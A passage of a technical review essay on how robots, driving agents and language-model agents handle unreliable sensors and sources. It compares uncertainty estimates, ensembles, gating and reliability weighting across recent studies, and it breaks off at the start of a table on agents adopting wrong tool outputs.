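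More refusals are not necessarily better, because the ground in this test was flat and the robot could have crossed safely every time. To show that its caution was worthwhile, the experiment would also have to count the falls avoided on dangerous ground and the time lost on safe ground. The trials on the real robot are more persuasive. It refused to step off a box whose edges hid the floor below. When the researchers taped over its front camera, it waited until the side cameras had shown the area ahead. The researchers do not report how the policy without variances behaved in these trials.

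### A driver who knows what is missing

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) gave a driving agent perfect information about perception errors. In the driving simulator CARLA, the agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible without hitting anything, using only the accelerator and the brake. It saw the road from above, as an image of only 4 by 25 pixels. Two cars ahead of it braked from time to time.

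The researchers created errors by deleting cars from this image. There were five cases: the image was correct, or it was missing the nearest car ahead, the car behind, both cars ahead, or all other cars. In a mixed test, the case changed at random every 50 to 400 time steps.

One agent trained on correct images, one on the mixture, and one on the mixture plus a code that identified the current case. From the code, the third agent could tell that a car was missing from the image, but not where the car was.

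The agent trained on correct images finished 85% of its runs when the image was correct. When the nearest car or both cars ahead were missing from the image, it crashed every time. Training on the mixture made the agent drive more defensively, and it finished 58% of mixed runs, compared with none for the agent trained on correct images. Adding the code had a less expected effect:

| Test | Finished without the code | Finished with it | Speed without the code (cm per step) | Speed with it |
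|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image | 70% | 60% | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Nearest car ahead missing | 3% | 0% | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Both cars ahead missing | 10% | 2% | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| All other cars missing | 2% | 0% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Mixture, as in training | 58% | 33% | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The informed agent was faster in four of the five tests but finished less often in all five. In the mixed test it braked less, stayed an average of 29 metres behind the car ahead instead of 38, and earned about 16% less reward. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the information lets the agent finish faster while accounting for risk, but their figures support only the claim about speed. In one episode they describe, the informed agent did use the code, dropping back when cars ahead were missing and closing up when only the car behind was missing, but it did not use it well enough to drive more safely.

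An agent can ignore an extra input, so the best possible policy with the code is at least as good as the best without it. The lower reward must therefore come from training. The difference in completion rates is too large to be explained by chance in 60 test runs, but the comparison has only one trained agent of each kind, so an unlucky training run could easily explain it.

The uninformed agent also found its own cue for detecting errors. When all the other cars were missing from the image, it braked 95% of the time and hardly moved. The simulated road always had other cars on it, so an image without them always meant an error.

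### Robots that stop looking

Several recent controllers for walking robots deal with bad camera images more directly. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-legged robot to ignore its depth camera when the image is useless. They hid the terrain from the teacher in some episodes so that it learned to walk both with and without sight. The student predicts the terrain features and a variance for them, and a gate passes vision to the policy or blocks it, based on the prediction, its variance and the body sensors. Training included labels that showed when the simulator had corrupted the image, so the robot did not have to discover for itself that it needed to detect bad images.

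Under strong corruption in simulation, the full system crossed 95 to 100% of the test terrains, depending on terrain type. A version with the same blind-walking teacher and the same corrupted images, but no variance and no gate, succeeded in 73 to 96% of attempts. When the teacher had never practised walking blind, the student failed every time. The teacher's practice at walking blind therefore mattered more than an explicit signal that vision had failed.

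The variance and the gate also respond to different things. When the robot jumped over a gap, the variance rose even though the image was clean. This happened because the edge had left the camera's view. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the variance as a relative signal, not a calibrated measure of error.

*CAP* (2026) uses no explicit reliability signal. Its two-legged robot, a Unitree G1, learns to reconstruct a clean depth image from a corrupted one. The robot's policy always receives both the resulting terrain features and a summary of recent body-sensor readings. With the camera partly covered, the real robot completed 19 of 20 trials. With the camera fully covered, it climbed stairs in all five attempts but failed all 15 attempts on platforms, gaps and mixed terrain, where it had no way to compensate for the missing view. The paper lists reliability estimation and risk-aware action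 as future work.

The paper also compares this design with a robot that switches from vision to body sensing alone when its reconstruction error is high. After both trained on the same noise, *CAP* succeeded 97.6% of the time under heavy corruption, and the switching robot 86.3%. This is weaker evidence against switching than it seems, because the researchers tuned the switching threshold for the best results and ended up with the highest value they tried, at which the robot relied on body sensing alone less than 1% of the time. The comparison mostly shows that using both inputs together works better than using vision features without the body-sensor summary.

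A robot can also judge its camera by the consequences of trusting it. In *VB-Com*, Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy with vision and one without, plus two networks that predict how much reward each policy would earn over the next few moments. These predictions use only the history of the body sensors, so a corrupted image cannot distort them directly. The robot switches to the blind policy if that policy's predicted reward is higher, or if the predictions fall below a threshold. The drawback is that the robot gets evidence of a camera error only after something has disturbed its movement, for example when its foot enters a gap that the camera missed.

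In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) instead attach an uncertainty to every point on the terrain map. The policy receives four numbers for each point, three for its position and one for its uncertainty, so it can distinguish observed ground from estimated ground. They trained the student with both the teacher's guidance and reward, which avoids the limits of only copying the teacher.

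### Which comparisons isolate the value of uncertainty?

A policy trained with noise and an uncertainty estimate may do better than an ordinary one because of the noise or because of the estimate. To separate the two effects, researchers need to train both policies with the same noise and give only one the estimate.

| Comparison | Same noisy training? | What the simpler version lacks | Effect of adding it |
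|---|---|---|---|
| Miki and colleagues | Yes | The gate | Actions closer to the teacher's, mostly when noise is small |
| van Marum and colleagues | No | All terrain measurements | Higher steps, but worse at trenches |
| Brunner and colleagues | Yes | The uncertainty estimates | Refusals at lower noise levels |
| Grabowsky and colleagues | Yes | The code for the current error | Faster driving, fewer completed runs |
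| Wang and colleagues | Yes | The variance, the gate and its labels | Average success of 99% instead of 85% |

The comparison by Brunner and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of giving a policy an estimated variance as input. The comparison by Wang and colleagues removes the gate and its labels at the same time, so it cannot show how much the variance contributes.

The variance and the driving code also differ in whether they add information. Brunner and colleagues' network calculates its variance from observations that the simpler policy also receives, so in principle that policy could work out the variance itself. An explicit variance can make the information easier to learn and use, but it can't add any. The driving code adds information because the coarse image often can't show whether a car is missing or the road is clear. The code should therefore have helped more than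 the variance, but it produced the worse result.

Practice under bad conditions helped much more than explicit uncertainty where its effect can be measured separately. In the driving study, training on faulty images raised the completion rate on mixed runs from 0 to 58%. Wang and colleagues' robot went from 0 to 85% average success when its teacher had practised walking blind, even without the gate.

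### Vision against touch

Robot hands face a similar choice between sensors, because a camera helps find an object but often cannot see the point of contact once the hand closes around it. *Adaptive Visuo-Tactile Fusion with Predictive Force Attention for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) uses measured and predicted forces to shift a policy's attention between vision and touch, without human labels for each stage of the task. *OmniVTA* (2026) learns a gate that gives touch more weight during contact. The average task score was 53.0% with the gate and 46.5% with the two inputs simply joined.

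Simply joining the inputs is still common, but *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) reports that it can lead a policy to depend on signals from the robot's joints because they reduce training error quickly. This suppresses learning from the camera. The resulting weights reflect which input was easier to learn from, which may not be the more reliable one. According to *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (2026), researchers usually compare more elaborate ways of combining vision and force only with simple joining or vision alone.

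These gates can also be useful without tracking reliability. Before a hand touches an object, a touch sensor that reports no contact may be accurate, but its reading doesn't help locate the object. A gate that ignores the sensor at that moment is responding to its relevance. To test for reliability, an experimenter would have to make the touch sensor noisier during contact and check whether the gate gave more weight to vision. *OmniVTA* includes a related test, which degraded the network that predicts future touch signals. At 60% of its best performance, the network predicted contact at the wrong times, and the gate set the wrong weights instead of compensating.

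## Do ensembles and Bayesian networks measure the reliability of inputs?

Brunner and colleagues gave their walking robot a variance for each quantity it estimated and a measure of how much several networks disagreed. These are the most common ways to make a network's uncertainty explicit, so they are natural standards for judging a policy that handles noise only implicitly. But disagreement between networks mainly shows where they lack training data, and a sensor can be unreliable in situations that the training data cover well.

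### How an ensemble divides its uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of networks that train separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, published a recipe that many later studies follow:

1. Give each network two outputs, a mean and a variance for the quantity it predicts.
2. Start each network from different random parameters and show it the training data in a different random order. The default is five networks.
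3. Train each network with the Gaussian loss that Brunner and colleagues also used.
4. Run all the networks on each new input and combine their predictions.

Some ensembles also give each member its own random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their results worse, perhaps because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

If member $m$ of $M$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

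$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

The left-hand sum is the average predicted noise, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The right-hand sum is the disagreement between members, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose one ensemble of three networks has trained for a long time with a poor sensor, and another has trained only briefly with a good one:

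| Sensor | Predicted means | Variance predicted by each member | Disagreement | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, well covered in training | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Good, barely covered in training | 0, 1, 2 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Ranking the sensors by disagreement alone would put the poor one first. Ranking them by total variance gives the correct order here, and inverse-variance weighting based on the total would give the poor sensor a weight of 0.16. But the total doesn't measure sensor quality either, because more training could reduce the second ensemble's total from 0.77 to 0.1 without any change in the sensor.

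Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried training ordinary networks on squared error and estimating uncertainty only from the spread of their predictions. On 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, this estimated the uncertainty less well than learning a variance did. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the data are noisier in one region than elsewhere. Total uncertainty rises in the noisy region, but a model could still learn little from more data there because it already has plenty.

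### What the predicted noise refers to

The average predicted noise describes the error in the network's output, which can differ a lot from the error in the sensor, so it doesn't measure the sensor's reliability any more than disagreement does. Suppose the distances in training have a variance of 1 cm². If the sensor's noise variance is also 1 cm², the best estimate of the distance has an error variance of 0.5 cm². If the noise variance is 9 cm², the error variance is 0.9 cm². A ninefold increase in the sensor's noise variance therefore raises the variance the network should predict by less than a factor of two.

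An ensemble also can't predict changes in noise that its input doesn't reveal. Suppose an ensemble of networks without memory predicts what a sensor will read at a known distance. The sensor's noise variance is 2 on clean days and 20 on dusty days, and the two are equally common. The loss is lowest when the networks predict a variance of 11 every day. After enough training, they all do this, so their disagreement is zero on both clean and dusty days. Giving each network a memory of earlier readings would help, but adding more networks would not.

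### Bayesian and evidential networks

An ensemble often substitutes for a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its connection strengths instead of a single value for each. ("Bayesian network" can also mean a kind of diagram of probabilities.) In principle, such a network averages its predictions over all settings of the connections, weighting each setting by its probability given the training data. The exact calculation is intractable, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that the quality of the result depends on the approximation and the prior.

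Such a network has a probability distribution over its parameters, whereas the ideal Bayesian filter for the trolley has one over the states of the trolley and its sensor. The network can therefore represent uncertainty about its parameters and still give a dusty sensor a fixed weight.

Charpentier and colleagues added four methods to a deep Q-network:

- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of units and repeats the prediction several times, treating each run like a member of an ensemble.
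- An ensemble of separate networks follows the recipe above.
- Deep kernel learning passes a network's features to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. It gives one uncertainty and doesn't separate the two kinds.
- An evidential network estimates how much training evidence it has for each input, and mixes its prediction with a vague prior accordingly.

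In the evidential network, the prior counts as one observation with a value of 0. If the network predicts a future reward of 10 and the current state has evidence worth 99 observations, the combined estimate is 990/100 = 9.9. If the state is so unfamiliar that the evidence is worth only 0.1 of an observation, the estimate falls to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.9, and epistemic uncertainty is high.

### Four requirements for agents

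Charpentier and colleagues also set out four requirements for uncertainty in reinforcement learning:

1. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains for longer in the same environment.
2. An agent should learn faster if it explores according to its epistemic uncertainty than if it explores according to its aleatoric uncertainty.
3. Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
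4. An agent that samples its actions from its epistemic uncertainty should also do better in new environments.

None of these requires the aleatoric estimate to match a known amount of noise, so an agent could meet all four without measuring the quality of its sensors.

The tests used three small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, with five training runs each. Only the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training. The third requirement was tested by replacing the agent's observations with pure Gaussian noise. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network detected the noise well, but dropout and the ensemble detected it poorly. Disagreement between networks can therefore fail even to detect unfamiliar inputs, probably because nothing forces separately trained networks to give different answers far from their training data.

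To sample from epistemic uncertainty, an agent with an ensemble picks one member at random and takes the action that member rates highest. Agents that did this earned more reward, in training and in changed environments, than agents that sampled from the predicted noise. The result supports the second and fourth requirements but is little evidence of how accurate the noise estimates were, because an agent that acts more randomly when rewards are noisier should do badly even if it estimates the noise perfectly.

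The test most like a dirty sensor added noise to the observations of agents that had trained without it. Strong noise reduced every agent's reward, and deep kernel learning and the evidential network consistently produced higher epistemic uncertainty for the noisy observations. Their uncertainty rose because the noise was new. If the agents had trained with it for long enough, their epistemic uncertainty should have been low even though the observations were just as inaccurate.

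Some papers call this kind of familiarity "reliability". In *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023) use the word for how thoroughly a controller has trained in a given state. By their definition, a controller is unreliable in a state it has never visited, even if its position sensor works perfectly there.

### How limited training hides part of the task

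Epistemic uncertainty can still matter to a policy that observes everything. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so using the map earns more reward. But if it reads fewer than 95% of the maps correctly in new zoos, looking through the windows would be better there.

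The map contains the answer, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. What the robot lacks is the correct rule for reading maps, because several rules fit the training zoos equally well. Ghosh and colleagues treat the true environment $\mathcal{M}$ as a hidden state, drawn at the start of each episode from the possibilities that remain after the training data $\mathcal{D}$. They call this the epistemic POMDP, and they prove that a policy's expected return in it equals its expected return at test time, provided that the prior is correct:

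$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\big]$$

The best policy therefore usually needs memory, because what happens during an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which an agent guesses what an image shows until it is right, losing a point for each mistake. A deep Q-network kept repeating the same wrong answer on new images because it had learned to get the training images right on the first guess.

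Suppose the agent's training leaves a 64% chance that an image shows a shirt and a 36% chance that it shows a coat. If the agent always answers "shirt", it never finishes 36% of such episodes. If it answers "shirt" first, remembers its mistake and switches, it makes 0.36 mistakes on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36. It then answers "shirt" 57% of the time and makes 0.96 mistakes on average.

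Ghosh and colleagues used an ensemble to approximate the best policy. They trained four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, and penalized each one for differing too much from the combined policy. The combined policy gave each action the highest probability that any of the four gave it, with the results rescaled to add up to one. On four video games with 200 training levels each, the combined policy did better than a standard agent on new levels in three games and about equally well in the fourth. An ensemble without the penalty helped less.

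The argument also applies to sensors. If an agent has trained in only a few noise conditions, it can't know from training alone how noisy its sensors are now, but its recent readings can help it estimate this. However, an ensemble built from samples of the training levels represents only possibilities that occur in those levels. If the noise was the same in all of them, no member will have learned how to handle a different amount.

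### Uncertainty scores for vision-language-action policies

Several studies from 2026 test these ideas on vision-language-action policies. These are large networks that turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint readings into a short sequence of movements. Many of these policies use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps along a learned velocity field until they form an action. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions.

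The simplest score is the spread among actions sampled from one policy. This spread can be large even when the policy is well trained. For example, if demonstrators passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the policy should produce both routes. The spread can still be useful. In *Look Where It Matters* (2026), a robot examines part of the image more closely when its sampled movements differ by more than a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold based on how well the spread predicted how much a closer look would reduce error.

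Other scores also need only one policy. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) measures whether the velocity field draws nearby paths together, which indicates how ambiguous the particular action is rather than how varied all possible actions are. *LM-X* (2026) adds a learned variance to the velocity field, but according to the paper, this doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty or guarantee safety in unfamiliar situations.

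Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, returned to ensembles. They fine-tuned the same pre-trained policy twice, with the data in a different order each time. To score an observation, they generate an action with one policy and, at each step, compare the velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$ that the two policies predict. The score is the average over steps and starting numbers of

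$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for random numbers to 1 for the finished action. A difference at the halfway point has a weight of 1, and the same difference at $s = 0.9$ has a weight of 9. They derived these weights from a formula for how far apart the two policies' distributions of actions are.

Tasks with higher scores had lower success rates, with rank correlations of −0.71, −0.53 and −0.44 for the three policies tested. As an alarm during operation, the score had a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the next best method and 50% for guessing. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures.

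In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) make four copies of a policy with small random changes to some of its connections, rather than training a second policy. They give all the copies the same starting numbers and score each run by how much the copies' actions differ. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, averaged 0.87 over 12 simulated test suites, compared with 0.81 for sampling actions from the unchanged policy.

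The size of the random changes affects this result. On a real robot arm, the AUROC fell from 0.75 with the best setting to 0.40, worse than chance, when the changes were three times as large. In the final test, where the arm had to pick up a black cup after training with a green one, a method that measured only the unfamiliarity of the policy's internal activity did better, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.86. Lee and Har changed the positions of objects, their appearance and the surroundings, but not the quality of the sensors.

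### Noise that raised the score but did no harm

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, tested sensor noise directly. They also replaced the second policy with a score that uses the policy's internal activity to measure how much the current observation differs from the training observations. If there is one training observation and its similarity to the current one is $k$, the score is approximately $1 - k^2$. This is 0 for an identical observation, 0.75 for a similarity of a half, and 1 for an entirely different observation. The formula does not include the correct actions or whether the robot succeeded.

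This score predicted differences between tasks about as well as the two-policy score of Römer and colleagues, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. But the number of training demonstrations for each task predicted them at least as well, with a correlation of 0.82. Within a single task, the scores hardly predicted which starting positions would lead to failure, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.61. The correlation between tasks mostly reflects how well training covered each task, so it's weak evidence that a score can measure how reliable the inputs are at a particular moment.

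Keller and colleagues then altered individual inputs. When they added mild random noise to both camera images, they observed no drop in success. The score for the wrist camera alone still distinguished noisy from clean images, with an AUROC of 0.82. The scores for the policy as a whole, including disagreement between two policies, barely did so, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.59. The wrist-camera score correctly identified the image as unusual, but it would have given a false alarm if used to predict failure.

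A sensor error can also go unnoticed. When the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 cm, one whole-policy score had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, and disagreement between two policies reached 0.62. A separate score for the position readings detected the error every time because the shifted readings were unlike those in training. It would have missed a 3 cm error that produced a familiar position.

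Across all the alterations, the ones that the scores detected more easily tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. Keller and colleagues caution that this relationship depends on which alterations they chose. It also depends on training. With the wrist image blacked out, the original policy never succeeded, while one that had trained with such images succeeded half the time. If the training observations had included blacked-out images, the familiarity score would have been low by construction, even though those images would still have shown nothing.

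### Ensembles and memory under observation noise

An ensemble cannot average out sensor noise, because all its members receive the same reading. If sensor B reads 6 cm too high, the error affects five networks as much as one. A policy with memory can average several readings instead.

Direct comparisons of ensembles and recurrent policies under observation noise seem to be rare. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, trained an ensemble to predict the next observation and used its total variance when estimating the value of actions. With Gaussian noise in the observations, their agent balanced a pole better than two standard agents and a version that used only the predicted mean. On a pendulum task, about 68% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, as expected if the predicted variance is accurate. This shows that an ensemble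 can predict noise accurately and that an agent can use those predictions to act better, but none of the agents used for comparison had a recurrent memory.

*HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) trained agents without noise and tested them with noise on two simulated control problems. Its ensemble was more robust than the methods it was compared with, but the paper does not name a recurrent agent among them. *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023) tested a recurrent policy that pushes objects, but reports no ensemble in its noise test. An error that stayed the same for a whole episode did more harm than noise that changed at every step, which did little.

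A fair experiment would need at least four agents, covering single networks and ensembles, each with and without memory, all trained on the same mix of noise levels. The agents should also use equal amounts of computation, since an ensemble of five networks might otherwise perform better only because it has five times as many parameters.

### A benchmark for what?

The two parts of the total variance respond differently to poor sensors and unfamiliar situations:

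| Situation | Disagreement | Average predicted noise | Accuracy of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sensor, familiar scene | Low | Low | High |
| Noisy sensor with a visible cue, common in training | Low | High | Low |
| Clean sensor, unfamiliar scene | Usually high | Unpredictable | High |
| Noisy sensor, noise absent from training | Usually high | Unpredictable | Low |

An ensemble can give similar scores in the last two rows, although the sensor is accurate in only one of them. Stopping or asking for help may be sensible in either case, but a robot with a second sensor has to distinguish the two cases to decide how much weight to give the first.

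Disagreement is therefore a fair benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for choosing which demonstrations to collect next. Römer and colleagues used their score to choose demonstrations on three real tasks, and average success after 150 demonstrations was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative. The average predicted noise is a fair benchmark for a policy that reads visible reliability cues. If the noise level is hidden, the policy should be compared with a filter that infers it from the same history, or with an ensemble whose members have memory.

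### Computing cost

A variance output adds little computation, because it needs only an extra final layer. A full ensemble multiplies the computation for both training and use by the number of members, although the networks can share most of their layers. *POETS* (2026) shared layers in this way with language models and reports an overhead of 7.7%, with little improvement beyond eight members. In *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), simulated laboratory robots did best with about ten policies, and success on an insertion task fell when the number rose to fifteen.

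For their real robot, Römer and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with cost:

| Version of the score | Balanced accuracy | Extra time per decision | Total time relative to the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four policies | 78% | 251 ms | 2.48 times |
| Two policies | 73% | 89 ms | 1.53 times |
| Two policies, shortest calculation | 70% | 32 ms | 1.19 times |
| One policy and a randomly altered copy | 68% | 29 ms | 1.17 times |

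These times exclude training the extra policies. In Keller and colleagues' experiments, using two policies added about 44 minutes of processor time to each round of collecting demonstrations, mostly to train the second policy, while using their familiarity score added about one minute. Scoring 500 starting positions took 39 minutes with two policies and 0.8 minutes with the familiarity score.

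## Do language-model agents weigh their sources by reliability?

The robots and simulated agents described so far were tested on the kind of task they were trained on. A large language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, and later from examples and rewards on many other tasks. Agents built on these models have to weigh a blurred photograph against a written description, or a search result against the model's own memory, but the models usually get no practice at either. Any reliability weighting the agents show is a by-product of training for something else.

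### Judging a length from text and an image

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, borrowed their method from psychophysics, the study of how people judge physical quantities. They asked nine models to estimate:

- the position of a marker on a line, from 0 to 1;
- the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one;
- the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path;
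- the duration of a conversation, from its transcript.

The last task used only text. In the other three, a model received text, an image or both. The text showed the lines as rows of keyboard characters and described the path in words. Each prompt also included the model's earlier trials. The researchers asked for a number without any reasoning, but they could only reduce GPT-5 Mini's reasoning, not turn it off.

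They varied reliability by blurring the images, either by a constant amount or increasingly over a session, and left the text unchanged. Blur is a visible cue to reliability, so a model could adjust how much weight it gives the images and the text without remembering anything.

The researchers then compared the answers each model gave when it had both text and image with the results of three formulas, which combined its answers to each cue alone. The first formula took the plain average. The second used the weight that best fitted the model's behaviour, so it described how the model combined the cues but couldn't show whether it combined them well. The third used inverse-variance weighting, which is Bayes-optimal for independent Gaussian errors. A simpler version of the third formula took the variances from the model's own answers, so a cue that always led to the same wrong answer would have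 looked perfectly reliable. A stricter version used the true values to correct each cue's consistent errors, and allowed for errors that the two cues shared.

Llama-4 Maverick, a model from Meta, combined the cues best. On all three tasks, it was most accurate when given both cues, and its error was lower than the Bayes-optimal formula's. A model can beat the formula because the formula is only the best weighted average of two separate answers, while a model given both cues at once can use one to interpret the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o gained from the second cue on two of the three tasks.

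GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined the cues poorly, most clearly on the path task. With the text alone, its error was about 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range. With the image alone, it was about 20%. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the image should get a weight of only 0.25%, but it affected GPT-5 Mini's answers more than it should have. A weight of 10%, for example, would raise the error to 2.2%, which is more than twice the error from the text alone but only about a ninth of the error from the image alone. Such a model would score well on an ordinary accuracy benchmark, and the score would not reveal the incorrect weighting.

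Ma and colleagues also scored whether models changed their behaviour in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, for instance by relying more on the typical values of earlier trials when an image was blurred. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, with 11.9 out of 15, ahead of Llama-4 Maverick with 10.9. But the score counts only the direction of each change, and for blur it uses only answers given when the model saw the image without text, so it doesn't measure how a model weighs an image against text. Better evidence comes from the line-ratio task, where many of the models gave the image less weight when it was blurred.

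### When the text and the image disagree

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, paired images with passages that supported a different answer. A passage might describe an overcast grey sky while the photograph shows a blue one. They built 2,765 such examples from questions about documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes, and tested four small open models on them. They blurred the images at six levels and replaced words in the passages with random ones, also at six levels, from none of the words to all of them, which made 36 combinations.

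They measured preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by that of the image's answer. Positive values favour the text. Let $\pi_0$ be the model's log-odds from the question alone, $s_T$ its log-odds after seeing only the text, and $s_V$ after seeing only the image. A calibrated observer that treats the text and the image as independent evidence should then have, after seeing both,

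$$s = s_T + s_V - \pi_0$$

The formula subtracts $\pi_0$ because both single-input answers already include it. Suppose $\pi_0$ is 0.5, $s_T$ is 2.5 and $s_V$ is −1.5. The text adds 2 to $\pi_0$ and the image subtracts 2, so the observer should end up back at 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability for the text's answer.

The models departed from this in a regular way. Barua and colleagues got a much better fit when they multiplied the evidence from each input by its own constant:

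$$s = \beta_T (s_T - \pi_0) + \beta_V (s_V - \pi_0) + \pi_0$$

With $\beta_T = 0.6$ and $\beta_V = 1$, the example gives −0.3, and the probability of the text's answer falls to 43%. The researchers fitted the constants on cases with at most one degraded input, then tested them on new examples with both inputs degraded. The table shows the share of the variation in preferences that each rule explained.

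| Model | Follow the more confident input | Calibrated observer | Fitted constants | Text constant divided by image constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

The models therefore blended the two inputs instead of following the clearer one. Replacing words in the text moved their preferences towards the image, and blurring the image moved them towards the text. On documents, the mildest blur switched Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's, probably because it made small print unreadable. The change was more gradual on the other two kinds of image.

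The results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether such models lean towards text or images. With clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image because it stated the answer directly. Qwen3.5-4B gave visual evidence more weight than textual evidence on all three sets of questions, but it still leaned towards the text on the real-world scenes because the textual evidence there was much stronger.

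None of this requires a separate estimate of reliability. The constants stay the same as the blur increases, but the image gives weaker evidence of the sky's colour and so adds less to the sum. The same happens with any damage that makes an input hard to read, but not with a sharp photograph of the wrong sky or a fluent but false report. A model can discount those only if it has information about the source. The study also can't show whether the constants are correct, because it counted neither answer in a conflict as right.

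### Tags that marked useful text

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on learning about sources, which first appeared in 2023. The experiment used Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people, with each person's name replaced by a random alias. Some training texts were definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and others were questions and answers about the aliases. Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random string. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag contradicted the answers.

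In a second stage of training, the model received new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions about them, so nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 training runs. The model had learned in the first stage how much to absorb from each source in the second, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

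In experiments that varied how well the tags predicted the truth, the model ignored tags that carried no information. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters. It also appeared in a small language model trained from scratch and in an image classifier.

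One result fits the paper's title less well. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, and it did not occur when they combined the two stages. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the model learned to treat the two sources differently, but weaker evidence that it learned to trust the reliable source more than an unfamiliar one.

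The tag seems to act while the model learns from a text rather than when it later answers. With the standard word order, probes of the model's activity during a question did not reveal which tag the definition had carried. Possibly, the first stage brings the model to a point where an update on a reliably tagged definition also changes its answers to related questions. These updates did point in more similar directions for the reliable tag, but the researchers did not find out why.

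Direct follow-ups seem to be rare. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a new interpretation of the effect but no new test. It describes the effect as inference to the best explanation, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because that best explains its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data and named realistic training data as an important next step. Most later experiments concern sources in the prompt, which an agent has to decide how far to trust while it works.

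### Plausible errors from tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tools that returned wrong results. They edited web search results to name, for example, a former German chancellor as the current one. They replaced a main claim in document summaries written by a second model, and they changed the numbers returned by a program that ran the agent's calculations. The table gives averages for the most plausible errors.

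| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the wrong result | Adopted it on items they could answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
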